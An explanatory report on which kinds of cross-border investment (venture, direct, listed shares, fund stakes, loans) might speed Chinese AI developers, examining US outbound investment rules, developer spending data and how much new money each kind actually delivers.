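# Which kinds of cross-border investment transfer AI capability

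## Kinds of cross-border investment and what an AI developer needs

Cross-border investment is money that people, companies and governments in one country put into businesses in another. They may buy shares, make loans, set up a subsidiary, or give the money to a fund manager who chooses investments for them. Most governments review some incoming foreign investment. The United States now also screens some outgoing investment, including investment in Chinese AI companies, on the theory that some investors bring a young company know-how and contacts as well as money.

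According to that theory, some kinds of investment are more dangerous than others. In practice, the kinds differ a good deal in who meets the company, what rights the investor acquires, and whether the company receives any new money. Much of what newspapers call investment in a company gives the company no money, because the buyer is paying another shareholder.

### The kinds of investment

Venture capital is investment in young private companies in exchange for shares. A venture firm raises a fund, uses it mostly to buy newly issued shares (so the money goes to the company), and usually takes a board seat or other influence. The median stake is about 20%, according to *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers*, Qiu's study of American venture firms that invest abroad. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed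 885 venture investors and found them least willing to negotiate on a group of contract terms that includes board control, the right to buy into later funding rounds in proportion to their stake, and the right to collect first if the company fails or sells cheaply.

The same investors reported spending about 18 hours of a 55-hour week with companies they had already funded. When asked what they did for these companies, 87% said they provided strategic guidance, 72% introductions to other investors, 69% introductions to customers and 46% help with hiring. The investors were describing their own usefulness, so these figures are better evidence that they worked with the companies than that the companies benefited.

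Venture firms often invest in groups. According to *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, the lead investor usually deals most closely with the company, while the other members act more as passive providers of capital. Two firms with the same class of shares in a start-up may therefore have very different amounts of contact with it, and one may never visit.

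In corporate venture capital the buyer is an operating company, which may want the technology as well as a return. It too normally pays for new shares. The people it sends to meet the start-up may be engineers or product managers who could use what they see. Qiu points out that an independent venture fund, by contrast, cannot directly exploit the technology of the companies it owns. Corporate shareholders' rights vary widely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the American AI developer's stock market listing, describes a class of shares with no ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A corporate shareholder without a vote can still deal with the developer constantly as its supplier or customer.

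Direct investment means building, buying or jointly running a business abroad, including joint ventures and research laboratories. The investor typically sends managers, engineers and equipment, and has the right to run the business or help run it. The OECD, which sets the standards for direct investment statistics, describes direct investment as a channel for goods, services and knowledge as well as capital. The investor brings in new money when it builds something or adds capital to a joint venture, but when it buys an existing company outright, the price goes to the previous owners.

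Official statistics use the same term differently. The OECD's *Main concepts and definitions of foreign direct investment* classes an investor with at least 10% of the votes in a foreign company as a direct investor, on the presumption that such a stake brings lasting influence over management. Below 10%, statisticians record a portfolio investment. The OECD concedes that some investors below the threshold have an effective voice in management and some above it have none, but it tells statisticians to apply the threshold strictly and to disregard board seats, exchanges of managers and the supply of technical information. A venture firm with 20% of the votes is therefore recorded as a direct investor, while one with 8% and a board seat is recorded as a portfolio investor, alongside pension funds. Loans from a parent company to its foreign subsidiary also count as direct investment. Statisticians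 assign a shell company with no physical presence to the country where it is legally domiciled, so American money that passes through an offshore vehicle may not be recorded as American. National totals of foreign direct investment are therefore a poor guide to which money came with know-how.

Listed shares trade on a stock exchange, where the buyer pays the seller and the company gets nothing. The company raises money only when it issues new shares, and a first public offering can include both new and existing shares. In Anthropic's, the company is selling new shares while existing holders sell some of theirs, and Anthropic states that it will receive none of the proceeds from the holders' sales. Buyers get one vote per share but will not control the company, since a company belonging to the founders will hold 50.1% of the general voting power and a separate trust can elect a majority of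 the board. An ordinary holder of listed shares rarely meets anyone at the company beyond its investor relations staff. Heavy buying can still help a company indirectly if it raises the share price, because the company can then raise the same amount of money by issuing fewer new shares.

A fund stake places a fund manager between the investor and the company. The investor, a limited partner, commits money to a fund but does not choose or manage what the fund buys. Pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds invest this way. Their money reaches the company if the manager buys new shares with it, but the investors' meetings and contractual rights are with the manager.

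A loan gives the company new money, which it must repay with interest. The lender gets no vote but may get a claim on the company's assets, regular financial reports, and promises from the company about how much more it will borrow. Some loans later convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to notes that had to be revalued as its stock rose, and regards those notes as effectively already converted.

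In policy debates, these investments are classed as active or passive. Active investors have contact with the company or influence over it, while passive investors hold only a financial claim. The legal form of an investment only loosely predicts which kind it is.

### What the money has to buy

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the work of building it. A frontier developer needs computing power, skilled researchers, engineering know-how, data, customers and money. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their figures come from their listing documents. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

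| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Computing took 70% of the total at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers can rent hardware instead of buying it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A developer with money can therefore get computing power fairly quickly, provided that someone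 has the chips and may legally supply them.

A developer with money can also hire skilled researchers, up to a point. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Engineering know-how is harder to price. It is largely knowledge of which designs and training methods work at full scale and which only look promising in small tests. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) works out what developers pay to acquire it by comparing each company's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of its final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over the twelve-month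 periods for which figures exist. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing, of which roughly $190 million went on experiments, generating training data and other work short of a final run.

A developer that learned from outside which experiments to skip could save part of that $190 million, and an investor with the right contacts might conceivably provide that information. But Denain and Wu list several other routes: publications, rumours, close study of a rival's model, or simply the news that something is possible. If companies behind the frontier relied mainly on outside knowledge, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

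Training data was once mainly text and code from the internet. It now also includes the output of stronger models, which a weaker developer can use to train its own, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power close only part of the gap. Anyone with access to the stronger model can attempt this, whether or not they own shares in the company that built it.

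Once investors stop funding its losses, an AI developer has to pay for computing with revenue from customers. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

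Money is on the list because it buys much of the rest, so people easily mistake funding for capability, which is what a developer can build. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, so an amount equal to about nine-tenths of its investors' money was still unspent. Capability can also grow faster than spending. Epoch AI puts the computing behind DeepSeek's R1 model at about a tenth of its own rough guess for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed, though it concludes in the same essay that computing power remains the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. A study showing that foreign investors increased a company's funding is therefore relevant, but it does not by itself show that the company could build better models, or build them sooner.

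### Telling help from good choosing

Companies with venture backing do better than companies without it. This alone is weak evidence that investors improve companies, because venture investors spend much of their effort picking companies that will do well. The average firm in the survey by Gompers and colleagues looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four. Economists call this picking "selection" and any improvement the investor causes "treatment".

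Suppose 100 AI start-ups look for foreign venture money and 20 get it. Within two years 10 of those 20 have built a competitive model, which is 50%. Of the 80 that got nothing, 8 have done so, which is 10%. The gap is 40 percentage points, and it is tempting to credit the investors with all of it. Now suppose we could run the two years again without the investors, and that 9 of the same 20 companies succeeded anyway, or 45%. The 40 points then split as follows:

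(50 − 45) + (45 − 10) = 5 points of treatment + 35 points of selection

A ban on such investment would stop one competitive model, but a government that attributed the whole gap to the investment would expect the ban to stop eight.

Researchers can't rerun the two years, so they look for events that change an investor's involvement for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. Bernstein and colleagues used new airline routes. Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City, had a venture investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The quickest trip between them required a stop in Chicago until 1988, when Delta Air Lines introduced a direct flight from Boston. The flight made visits easier but could not affect selection, because the investor had already chosen Anesta.

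Other things besides the flight changed in 1988, so a difference-in-differences study subtracts the change at companies that got no new flight from the change at Anesta. To use invented numbers, if Anesta went from four patents a year to seven, and the comparison companies went from four to five, the estimated effect of the flight is (7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2 patents a year. The calculation assumes that without the flight, patenting would have changed by the same amount at both. A boom in Salt Lake City would break that assumption, so Bernstein and colleagues also adjusted for that year's changes at other companies in the same city and in the investor's city. Their design isolates the effect of contact with an investor who has already invested, and cannot show the effect of the investor's money.

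Researchers in this area usually rely on patents because they are public, dated and easy to count. They measure how much a company invents by its number of patents, and how much those inventions matter by the number of later citations per patent. Each patent cites earlier patents that it builds on or must distinguish itself from, so citations can also trace knowledge as it moves between companies. Qiu takes patents that a foreign start-up had applied for before its first American venture investor arrived, and checks whether Americans cite them more often afterwards. The investor cannot have improved a patent that already existed, so a rise suggests that more Americans came to know of it. Citations might also rise because the investor picked a company whose inventions were about to become famous. In that case citations from third countries should rise as well, so Qiu checks those too.

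Patent data are a weak measure for frontier AI. Patent examiners add some citations themselves, so a citation does not prove that the inventor had read the earlier patent. The more serious problem is that much of what an AI developer knows is in code, unpublished experimental results and the heads of its staff, and patent counts capture little of it. Evidence from drug and software start-ups shows what investors can do for a company, but applying it to a company that trains large models requires a separate argument.

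For each kind of investment, a direct test would compare the date when a developer released a model of a given standard with an estimate of when it would have reached that standard without the investment. The estimate has to allow for replacement, because a company that loses one investor looks for another. If others supply all of the missing money, the developer loses only the original investor's advice and contacts. If the investor had merely bought shares from another holder on an exchange, the developer received no money from the purchase, so there is none to replace.

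## The view that active investors carry know-how and passive ones do not

When the United States began to restrict private investment in Chinese AI, its main stated reason was the advice and contacts that investors bring. In Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, President Biden found that China was pursuing a long-term strategy to develop technologies critical to its military and intelligence services. He also found that China was exploiting, or could exploit, certain American investments for this purpose, including the "intangible benefits that often accompany United States investments and that help companies succeed". The order's detailed rules are in the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which took effect in January 2025.

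### The argument

According to the U.S. Treasury, China's government tries to direct companies towards technologies it wants for national security, and to compel them to share what they develop with its armed forces and security services. A private AI company's progress can therefore become military progress. American investors may speed that progress by more than their money alone would, because "U.S. investments are often more valuable than their capital alone".

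Weinstein and Luong had made a similar case in a 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that early venture investors especially can bring mentoring, coaching, a recognised name and a network. They also worried about tacit expertise, the unwritten know-how that people pass on by working together. The argument is most persuasive when a company could easily raise the same money at home. A Chinese start-up that loses an American investor may soon find a Chinese one, but the new investor may never have helped a software company grow from ten employees to a thousand.

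An investor also needs a reason to spend time on the company, which ownership provides. The U.S. Treasury repeatedly explains its choices by saying that an owner has the "opportunity and incentive" to help. If good advice would raise a company's value by $10 million, a venture firm with a 20% stake would gain $2 million by giving it. Someone with $10,000 of shares in a listed company worth $10 billion would gain $10 from the same increase, and could not get a meeting with management to offer the advice.

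All of this is plausible, but the U.S. government has offered little evidence for it. During the public consultation, one respondent objected that the restrictions rested on assumptions about China's government and businesses that the evidence did not support. The U.S. Treasury replied by citing the president's finding, which assumes that the intangible benefits help companies succeed and does not estimate how much.

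### What each benefit could do for an AI developer

The Treasury lists five intangible benefits: standing, managerial help, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and access to further finance. The list also applies to makers of chips and quantum computers, so it is partly guesswork how each benefit would help an AI developer move faster.

Lending its reputation takes the least effort from an investor. When a well-known fund invests, outsiders can infer that experienced people examined the company and liked it. A researcher with two job offers may then choose the start-up with the famous backer, and a cloud company with more demand than chips may serve that start-up first. A sovereign wealth fund that buys 1% and never contacts the company can provide this benefit just as well, so a theory about active investors explains it poorly.

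Managerial help is closer to what people usually mean by know-how. A board member who has seen other companies grow can advise on pricing, when to hire a finance chief, or whether to spend half the company's cash on one training run. Little of this advice concerns machine learning, and a venture partner seldom knows how to train a model. An investor with stakes in several AI developers might know which expensive experiments had failed elsewhere, which would be more valuable. But sharing this would usually breach the investor's duty of confidence to another company, so such warnings should be uncommon.

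Talent networks matter because few people have carried out a very large training run. An investor who knows some of them can arrange introductions that a recruiter could not. An introduction may not be enough for a Chinese developer to hire them, because DeepSeek pays junior researchers far less than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

Market access builds capability more slowly, because the company has to win customers first. MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 covered about a sixth of its spending. An investor who found it foreign customers would help it pay for computing, and it would learn from their complaints where its models fail.

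Help raising further finance could affect the model fastest. If an American lead investor persuades others to join the next round, the developer can rent more computing as soon as the money arrives, provided that someone may legally supply it. This benefit is also the hardest to distinguish from money. The introduction added little if Chinese investors would have funded the round anyway, and otherwise the American investor indirectly contributed more capital.

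### American investors in Chinese AI, 2015–2021

In a report for CSET, Weinstein and Luong tried to measure this investment using Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up financing. They report that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or 17% of the 2,299 such deals by investors from all countries. Of the American deals, 91% were at venture stages, when investors help most according to the theory.

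The rounds that included an American investor raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. The $40.2 billion includes money from every investor in those rounds, so if an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, it includes the whole $100 million. CSET does not know how much of the $40.2 billion came from Americans.

Dividing the totals by the number of deals gives an average of about $100 million for rounds with an American investor and $37 million for the rest. These figures don't show whether American investors helped companies raise more or picked companies that could already raise a lot. The first average is also far above the size of a typical first round, so a few very large rounds probably account for most of the money. Venture investment made up 91% of the deals, but its share of the dollars could be much lower.

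Chinese investors were the main source of finance throughout. Of the deals with no American participant, 92% by number and at least 71% by value had only Chinese investors. CSET judged American investment to be limited but worth tracking. It advised policymakers to understand this investment fully before acting, starting with a pilot scheme to collect data. CSET's figures end before DeepSeek and several other leading Chinese developers were founded.

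### How the 2024 rule sorts investments

Regulators cannot easily observe advice, and the Treasury had a legal reason not to regulate it. One respondent argued that the draft rule in effect regulated access to expertise and professional networks, and that the emergency-powers law behind the president's order does not let the government control the sharing of information this way. The Treasury answered that giving a company such access is not a covered transaction. Its rule applies only when an American buys, lends, builds or joins something. An American who advises a Chinese AI start-up for free is therefore outside the rule, though export controls may apply to technical advice. Buying a few shares in the start-up would bring that person under the rule.

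The rule applies to investment in companies connected with China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A covered investment is either banned or notifiable, meaning the investor must report it to the Treasury. For AI companies, this depends on what the system is for and how much computing was used to train it.

| Kind of investment | Treatment under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|
| Shares in a private company | Covered |
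| Convertible debt and other rights to acquire shares | Covered at purchase and again at conversion |
| Loan with a share of profits, a right to appoint directors, or similar rights | Covered |
| Ordinary loan, including one secured on shares | Not covered, unless the lender later seizes the shares |
| New business, or moving an existing one into a covered field | Covered if the investor knows of or plans that result |
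| Joint venture anywhere in the world | Covered if the investor knows it will do, or plans, covered work |
| Limited partner's stake in an American fund | Not covered; the fund itself must comply |
| Limited partner's stake in a foreign fund | Covered in some cases, with exceptions for stakes up to $2 million and for investors with a contractual assurance |
| Listed shares and index funds | Excepted, unless they bring more than ordinary minority rights |
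| Unlisted shares that an underwriter buys for a public offering | Covered |

Private shares clearly give the buyer both the opportunity and the incentive to help the company. Convertible debt was more contested. One respondent argued that venture firms start helping as soon as they buy a convertible instrument, so its later conversion into shares brings no new help. The U.S. Treasury acknowledged that this might be true of some investments but still covered both the purchase and the conversion in the rule. It reasoned that conversion often opens a direct channel between investor and company, and that the company may have moved into sensitive work since the purchase. The rule exempts conversions of instruments that investors acquired before it took effect.

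The rule covers lending only if the lender acquires something like an owner's position. The draft would have covered a loan that let the lender "make management decisions", and lenders asked whether this included the standard conditions that banks attach to loans. The U.S. Treasury replaced the phrase with a test of whether the lender's rights are typical of share ownership but not of a loan. A lender that seizes shares after a default becomes an owner, with an owner's reasons to help the company. But the rule applies only if the lender knew what kind of company it was dealing with both when it made or bought the loan and when it took the shares.

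With a new business or joint venture, the company that would receive the help may not exist when the American partner commits itself, so the U.S. Treasury looks at plans, as shown in letters, business plans and presentations to potential investors. It reads "joint venture" in the everyday sense of two parties contributing money or assets and sharing the profits and losses. A technology licence would not normally count as one, though it can transfer technology more directly than a board seat does. The rule is therefore not a general barrier to the transfer of know-how, and the Treasury intended it to work alongside export controls.

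Fund stakes fit the theory less well, since a limited partner deals with the fund manager and not with the companies. If the fund is American, the rule applies to the fund but not to its limited partners. If the fund is foreign, the rule applies to an American limited partner who knew the fund was likely to invest in a Chinese company in the covered sectors, provided the fund then makes a deal that would be covered if an American made it. The limited partner is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million or gets a binding promise that the fund will not use its money for such deals. The promise restricts where the money goes but not whether anyone gives advice, so the Treasury is mostly regulating money in this part of the rule.

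The exception for listed shares and index funds has the widest practical effect because it leaves ordinary stock market investors free to buy. It depends on the rights that come with the shares, so an investor who also obtained a board seat would not qualify. The U.S. Treasury defended the rule's scope by saying it had tried to spare routine financial activity that was unlikely to transfer intangible benefits along with capital.

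The U.S. Treasury's rule covers some roles in an initial public offering but not others. An investment bank that underwrites an offering may buy shares before trading begins and resell them to the public. One respondent asked the Treasury to exempt banks that briefly hold some of the shares because demand fell short. The Treasury refused, saying that these deals combine a share purchase with every intangible benefit on its list. Once the shares trade on an exchange, members of the public can buy them under the exception. The rule also doesn't cover a bank that advises on the offering without acquiring shares, although its advice and introductions may be just as useful to the company.

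The rule also exempts shares that employees receive as pay, though an American engineer at a Chinese AI developer would probably bring more technical knowledge than any venture partner. The U.S. Treasury reasoned that such employees are generally not providing capital in the way that concerned it, and it did not want to harm their job prospects. The rule thus targets know-how that arrives with investment, but an AI developer can also acquire a great deal of know-how without taking investment.

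### The proposed rule of October 2026

Any later president could have revoked Biden's order. Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, some members had been trying to legislate since 2016, partly because they were concerned about the transfer of American technology and know-how. The House Select Committee on China, which had earlier investigated five American venture firms, pushed hardest for legislation.

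On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules under the Act that would forbid Americans to invest in any covered company that develops an AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". At present, some investments in AI companies need only be reported, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. A venture stake in a maker of delivery drones would face the same ban as one in a frontier developer, even if the drone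 maker could contribute little to frontier AI.

The proposal would also cover more companies. A company would be covered if a Chinese citizen, company or public body could direct its management through shares, a contract or other means. It could also be covered if its main business activities are in China, even with its headquarters elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to catch cases like Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. American executives at foreign firms would have to report any notifiable deal that they knowingly direct. The proposal would also add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries.

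The Treasury's proposed rule would keep the most important exception for passive investors. It excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases, and applies only to investments above $50,000, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, Associated Press, 2026). The Act also largely retains the existing programme's exceptions, according to *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (Skadden, 2026). The $50,000 threshold makes the rule easier to administer but has little to do with whether an investor carries know-how. A senior AI researcher who invests $40,000 in a friend's start-up could bring it more know-how than a fund that invests $40 million.

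Experience with the current programme gives only a rough idea of how much investment it affects. The U.S. Treasury's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, for chip and AI companies together. They came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs. That is about 57 a year, the same as the yearly average in CSET's older count of American deals, but the two figures measure different things because CSET counted only AI companies and the notifications leave out banned deals. The notifications also leave out deals that investors abandoned because of the rule or failed to report. The Treasury has been monitoring investments that it suspects were banned or should have been notified, but it may have few staff for this. Skadden noted in January that Congress had authorised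 up to $150 million for the programme, while the Treasury's current budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new staff.

The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2024 rule remains in force in the meantime, and the new one would not apply retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

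Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, welcomes the proposal but does not share the theory behind its exceptions. He told the Associated Press that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". If he is right, an investor who buys new shares and never speaks to the company may be as much of a concern as one with a seat on its board.

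## The view that any foreign capital speeds development

Singleton's remark rests on the idea that money is fungible, meaning that one dollar buys the same computing as any other. A Chinese AI developer can buy chips as easily with a pension fund's money as with money from a venture partner who phones every week. Money provided for one purpose also frees money for another. If a foreign lender pays for a developer's new offices, the developer can spend its office budget on a training run. People who take this view want the United States to restrict passive investment too, including the listed shares that its rules now exempt.

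Since buyers of listed shares usually pay other shareholders, supporters of the view need to explain how the money reaches the company. They seldom do, but it could happen in several ways.

### How passive money could reach a developer

Chinese developers now pay for much of their frontier training by selling shares and bonds to stock market investors. In July 2026 MiniMax set out to raise HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) to spend on AI infrastructure and models (Hsiao, 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). That is more than six times what it spent in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised about $4 billion in one sale the same month, about 40 times the average funding round with an American investor in CSET's data (about $100 million).

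Americans can buy in some of these sales. In *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026), its announcement to the Hong Kong exchange, MiniMax allowed the banks handling the sale, Morgan Stanley and UBS, to offer the securities to large American institutions. It did not name the buyers. According to Ervine's *Updated FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), the U.S. Treasury confirmed in December 2025 that the rule's exception for listed shares also covers new shares of a class that already trades and bonds that convert into listed shares. The rule therefore doesn't stop an American fund that never speaks to management from putting new money into a Chinese frontier developer. The case for worrying about passive investors is clearest in these sales because the money goes straight to the company.

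Buying a company's existing shares can help it only indirectly, through the share price. Z.ai sold new shares in July at HK$1,588 each. It issued 19.78 million of them, equal to 4.25% of its Hong Kong shares after the sale, according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). At the HK$116.20 price of its January listing, it would have had to issue about 270 million shares to raise the same sum, or 38% of the resulting total. Strong demand for its shares let Z.ai raise the money by issuing far fewer of them.

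Index funds probably caused little of that rise. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the Hang Seng Tech Index, which added Z.ai and MiniMax on 8 June. Morgan Stanley estimated that funds tracking the index would need to buy $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion of the two companies' shares, and JPMorgan estimated about $4 billion, according to 经济参考报's *智谱、Minimax双双纳入恒生科技指数* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. But by 5 June, before the change took effect, Z.ai's shares already cost eleven times their January price. They rose 27% on 22 May, but the index company announced its decision after trading closed that day, so investors were at most anticipating it. More index buying followed at the end of August, when MSCI, the largest provider of international indexes, added Z.ai to its China index, according to Xinhua's *China's Zhipu AI, 32 other Chinese stocks added to key index*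 (2026).

A busy stock market may also draw in venture investors earlier, because they make their profit when they sell. Suppose a venture firm wants a return of 25% a year and expects to sell its stake for $100 million. The most it can pay today is about $17 million (100 ÷ 1.25⁸) if it must wait eight years to sell, but about $33 million (100 ÷ 1.25⁵) if it can sell after five. Passive buyers of listed shares might therefore indirectly increase funding for start-ups. In June and July, some early shareholders of Z.ai and MiniMax became free to sell for the first time. JPMorgan expected demand from index funds and mainland Chinese investors to absorb part of the selling, which would help investors who hope to back the next Chinese developer and sell their shares in the same way.

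Limited partners are passive too, but the fund managers they pay may be very active. A $200 million venture fund might put $10 million into each of 20 start-ups and advise them all. If a university endowment withdrew its $40 million and nobody replaced it, the fund could back only 16, and the other four would lose the manager's advice as well as the money. Even someone who thinks only know-how matters therefore has a reason to care about this kind of passive investment.

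### Who wants to restrict passive investment

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, warned that adding Chinese shares to indexes "automates" American investment in Chinese companies. Someone saving for retirement in an emerging markets fund may own Chinese shares without ever having decided to invest in China.

After investigating venture firms, the House Select Committee on the CCP took up the same concern in *How American Financial Institutions Provide Billions of Dollars to PRC Companies*. Its Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report in April 2024. The committee obtained records from MSCI and from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and bought or gathered data on the rest of the industry. It searched American funds for Chinese companies that appear on government blacklists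 and similar warning lists, or that belong to the same group as a company on those lists.

The committee found $6.457 billion invested in 63 companies by 526 funds under 152 managers. Vanguard and BlackRock held about $1.9 billion each. Funds that follow MSCI's indexes accounted for $3.7 billion of the total. The committee argued that an index provider also gives a company a "stamp of approval" by including it. This approval resembles standing, the first intangible benefit the Treasury lists.

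The $6.457 billion is the value of the funds' holdings in 2023. The committee wrote that financial institutions "provided" this money to the companies, but the funds may have bought most of the shares from other investors, and the committee did not estimate how much the companies received. Little of the total was in AI companies. The largest holding, $1.1 billion, was in a property developer, and the next largest was in a company that runs mobile phone masts. iFlytek, which makes speech recognition and language models, accounted for $134 million, or 2%. The AI chip designer Cambricon and the server maker Inspur are also on the committee's list, with smaller sums.

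The committee asked Congress to ban both active and passive investment in blacklisted companies, their subsidiaries and their parents. It argued partly that Americans' savings should not be in companies that build weapons for China or use forced labour. A reader can accept that argument without believing that the savings speed up anyone's technology. The committee's current chairman, John Moolenaar, is more concerned with the funding itself. In July 2026 he and Senator Rick Scott asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to limit Chinese military companies' ability to "raise funds" there, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026).

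Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the fullest economic case. Scissors (2024), in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, concedes that portfolio investment is "less valuable dollar for dollar than direct investment", partly because it transfers less technology. But there is far more of it. Americans held $910 billion of Chinese and Hong Kong securities at the end of 2022, compared with $215 billion of direct investment. The first figure comes from Federal Reserve researchers who traced money that official statistics had recorded as going to the Cayman Islands and similar places. (MiniMax is itself a Cayman company.)

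Holdings can also grow without new investment when share prices rise. Scissors argues that Americans must have sent a great deal of new money, because their holdings grew by 166% between 2016 and 2020 while the main Shanghai share index rose barely 10%. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the largest American holdings, such as Alibaba and Tencent, do not trade in Shanghai. Even if Americans did send new money, it may have gone to other shareholders rather than to the companies.

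Supporters of restrictions disagree about how to design them. Scissors wants Congress to ban all American investment in three to six critical sectors. He applies the fungibility argument to company blacklists, which he thinks would fail because the Chinese state would move assets from a blacklisted company to another. Bauerle Danzman (2024), a political scientist who submitted a statement to the same commission, takes a middle position. She would keep the existing blacklist, which forbids Americans from trading the securities of named companies, and let the government add companies from more sectors.

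The Trump administration considered going further in a February 2025 memorandum, which raised the possibility of restricting purchases of listed securities with money from pension funds, university endowments and other limited partners, as the law firm McDermott notes. Rhodium Group's *How Many PRC Issuers Could Be Affected* (2025) estimated that this could affect 2,134 of the 5,396 companies listed in mainland China, though most of the sectors in the memorandum were unrelated to AI. But the Treasury's October 2026 proposal kept the exception for stock purchases.

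### Counting the new money

An investment can speed up a developer in this way only if the developer ends up with money it would otherwise have lacked. That amount is:

Net new money = amount invested × (1 − substitution rate)

The substitution rate is the share of the money that other investors would have supplied if the foreign investor had not invested. The amount invested includes only money that reaches the company. The rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

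| An American investor spends $100 million on | Amount reaching the company | Assumed substitution rate | Net new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in a venture round, with few other investors interested | $100 million | 20% | $80 million |
| New shares in a venture round, with many others interested | $100 million | 90% | $10 million |
| Existing shares on an exchange | $0 | 90% | $0 |

Supporters of the view would say that the last row leaves out the share price, and they would be right. Suppose the company is worth $10 billion and that a $100 million purchase would raise its value by 1% if nobody else would have bought. If other investors would have made 90% of the purchase anyway, the American raises the value by only 0.1%. When the company next sells $1 billion of new shares, it gets a little more for them:

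$1,000 million × 1% × (1 − 0.9) = $1 million

That is a tenth of what the venture round brings at the same substitution rate. With a price effect of 5% and a substitution rate of 50%, the company would gain $25 million, which is no longer trivial. It gains nothing if it sells no new shares while the price is higher.

Scissors's argument from scale can be roughly checked against his own figures, which show that Americans hold 4.2 times as much in Chinese securities as in direct investment. For the two totals to matter equally, a dollar of portfolio investment would need to do about 24% as much for China as a dollar of direct investment. Money spent on existing shares may well do less than that, while money spent on new shares and bonds could easily do more. Official figures do not show how much of the $910 billion Americans spent on new shares and bonds.

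### Would other investors simply take over?

The main objection is that large markets replace passive investors at little cost. Every share that an American fund sells has a buyer, so the sale takes no money out of the company, whose only loss comes from a lower share price. If the price falls while the company's prospects stay the same, other investors buy the underpriced shares until the price mostly recovers. A listed company doesn't have to do anything to replace a shareholder who sells, while a start-up that loses its lead investor may have to search for months for another one.

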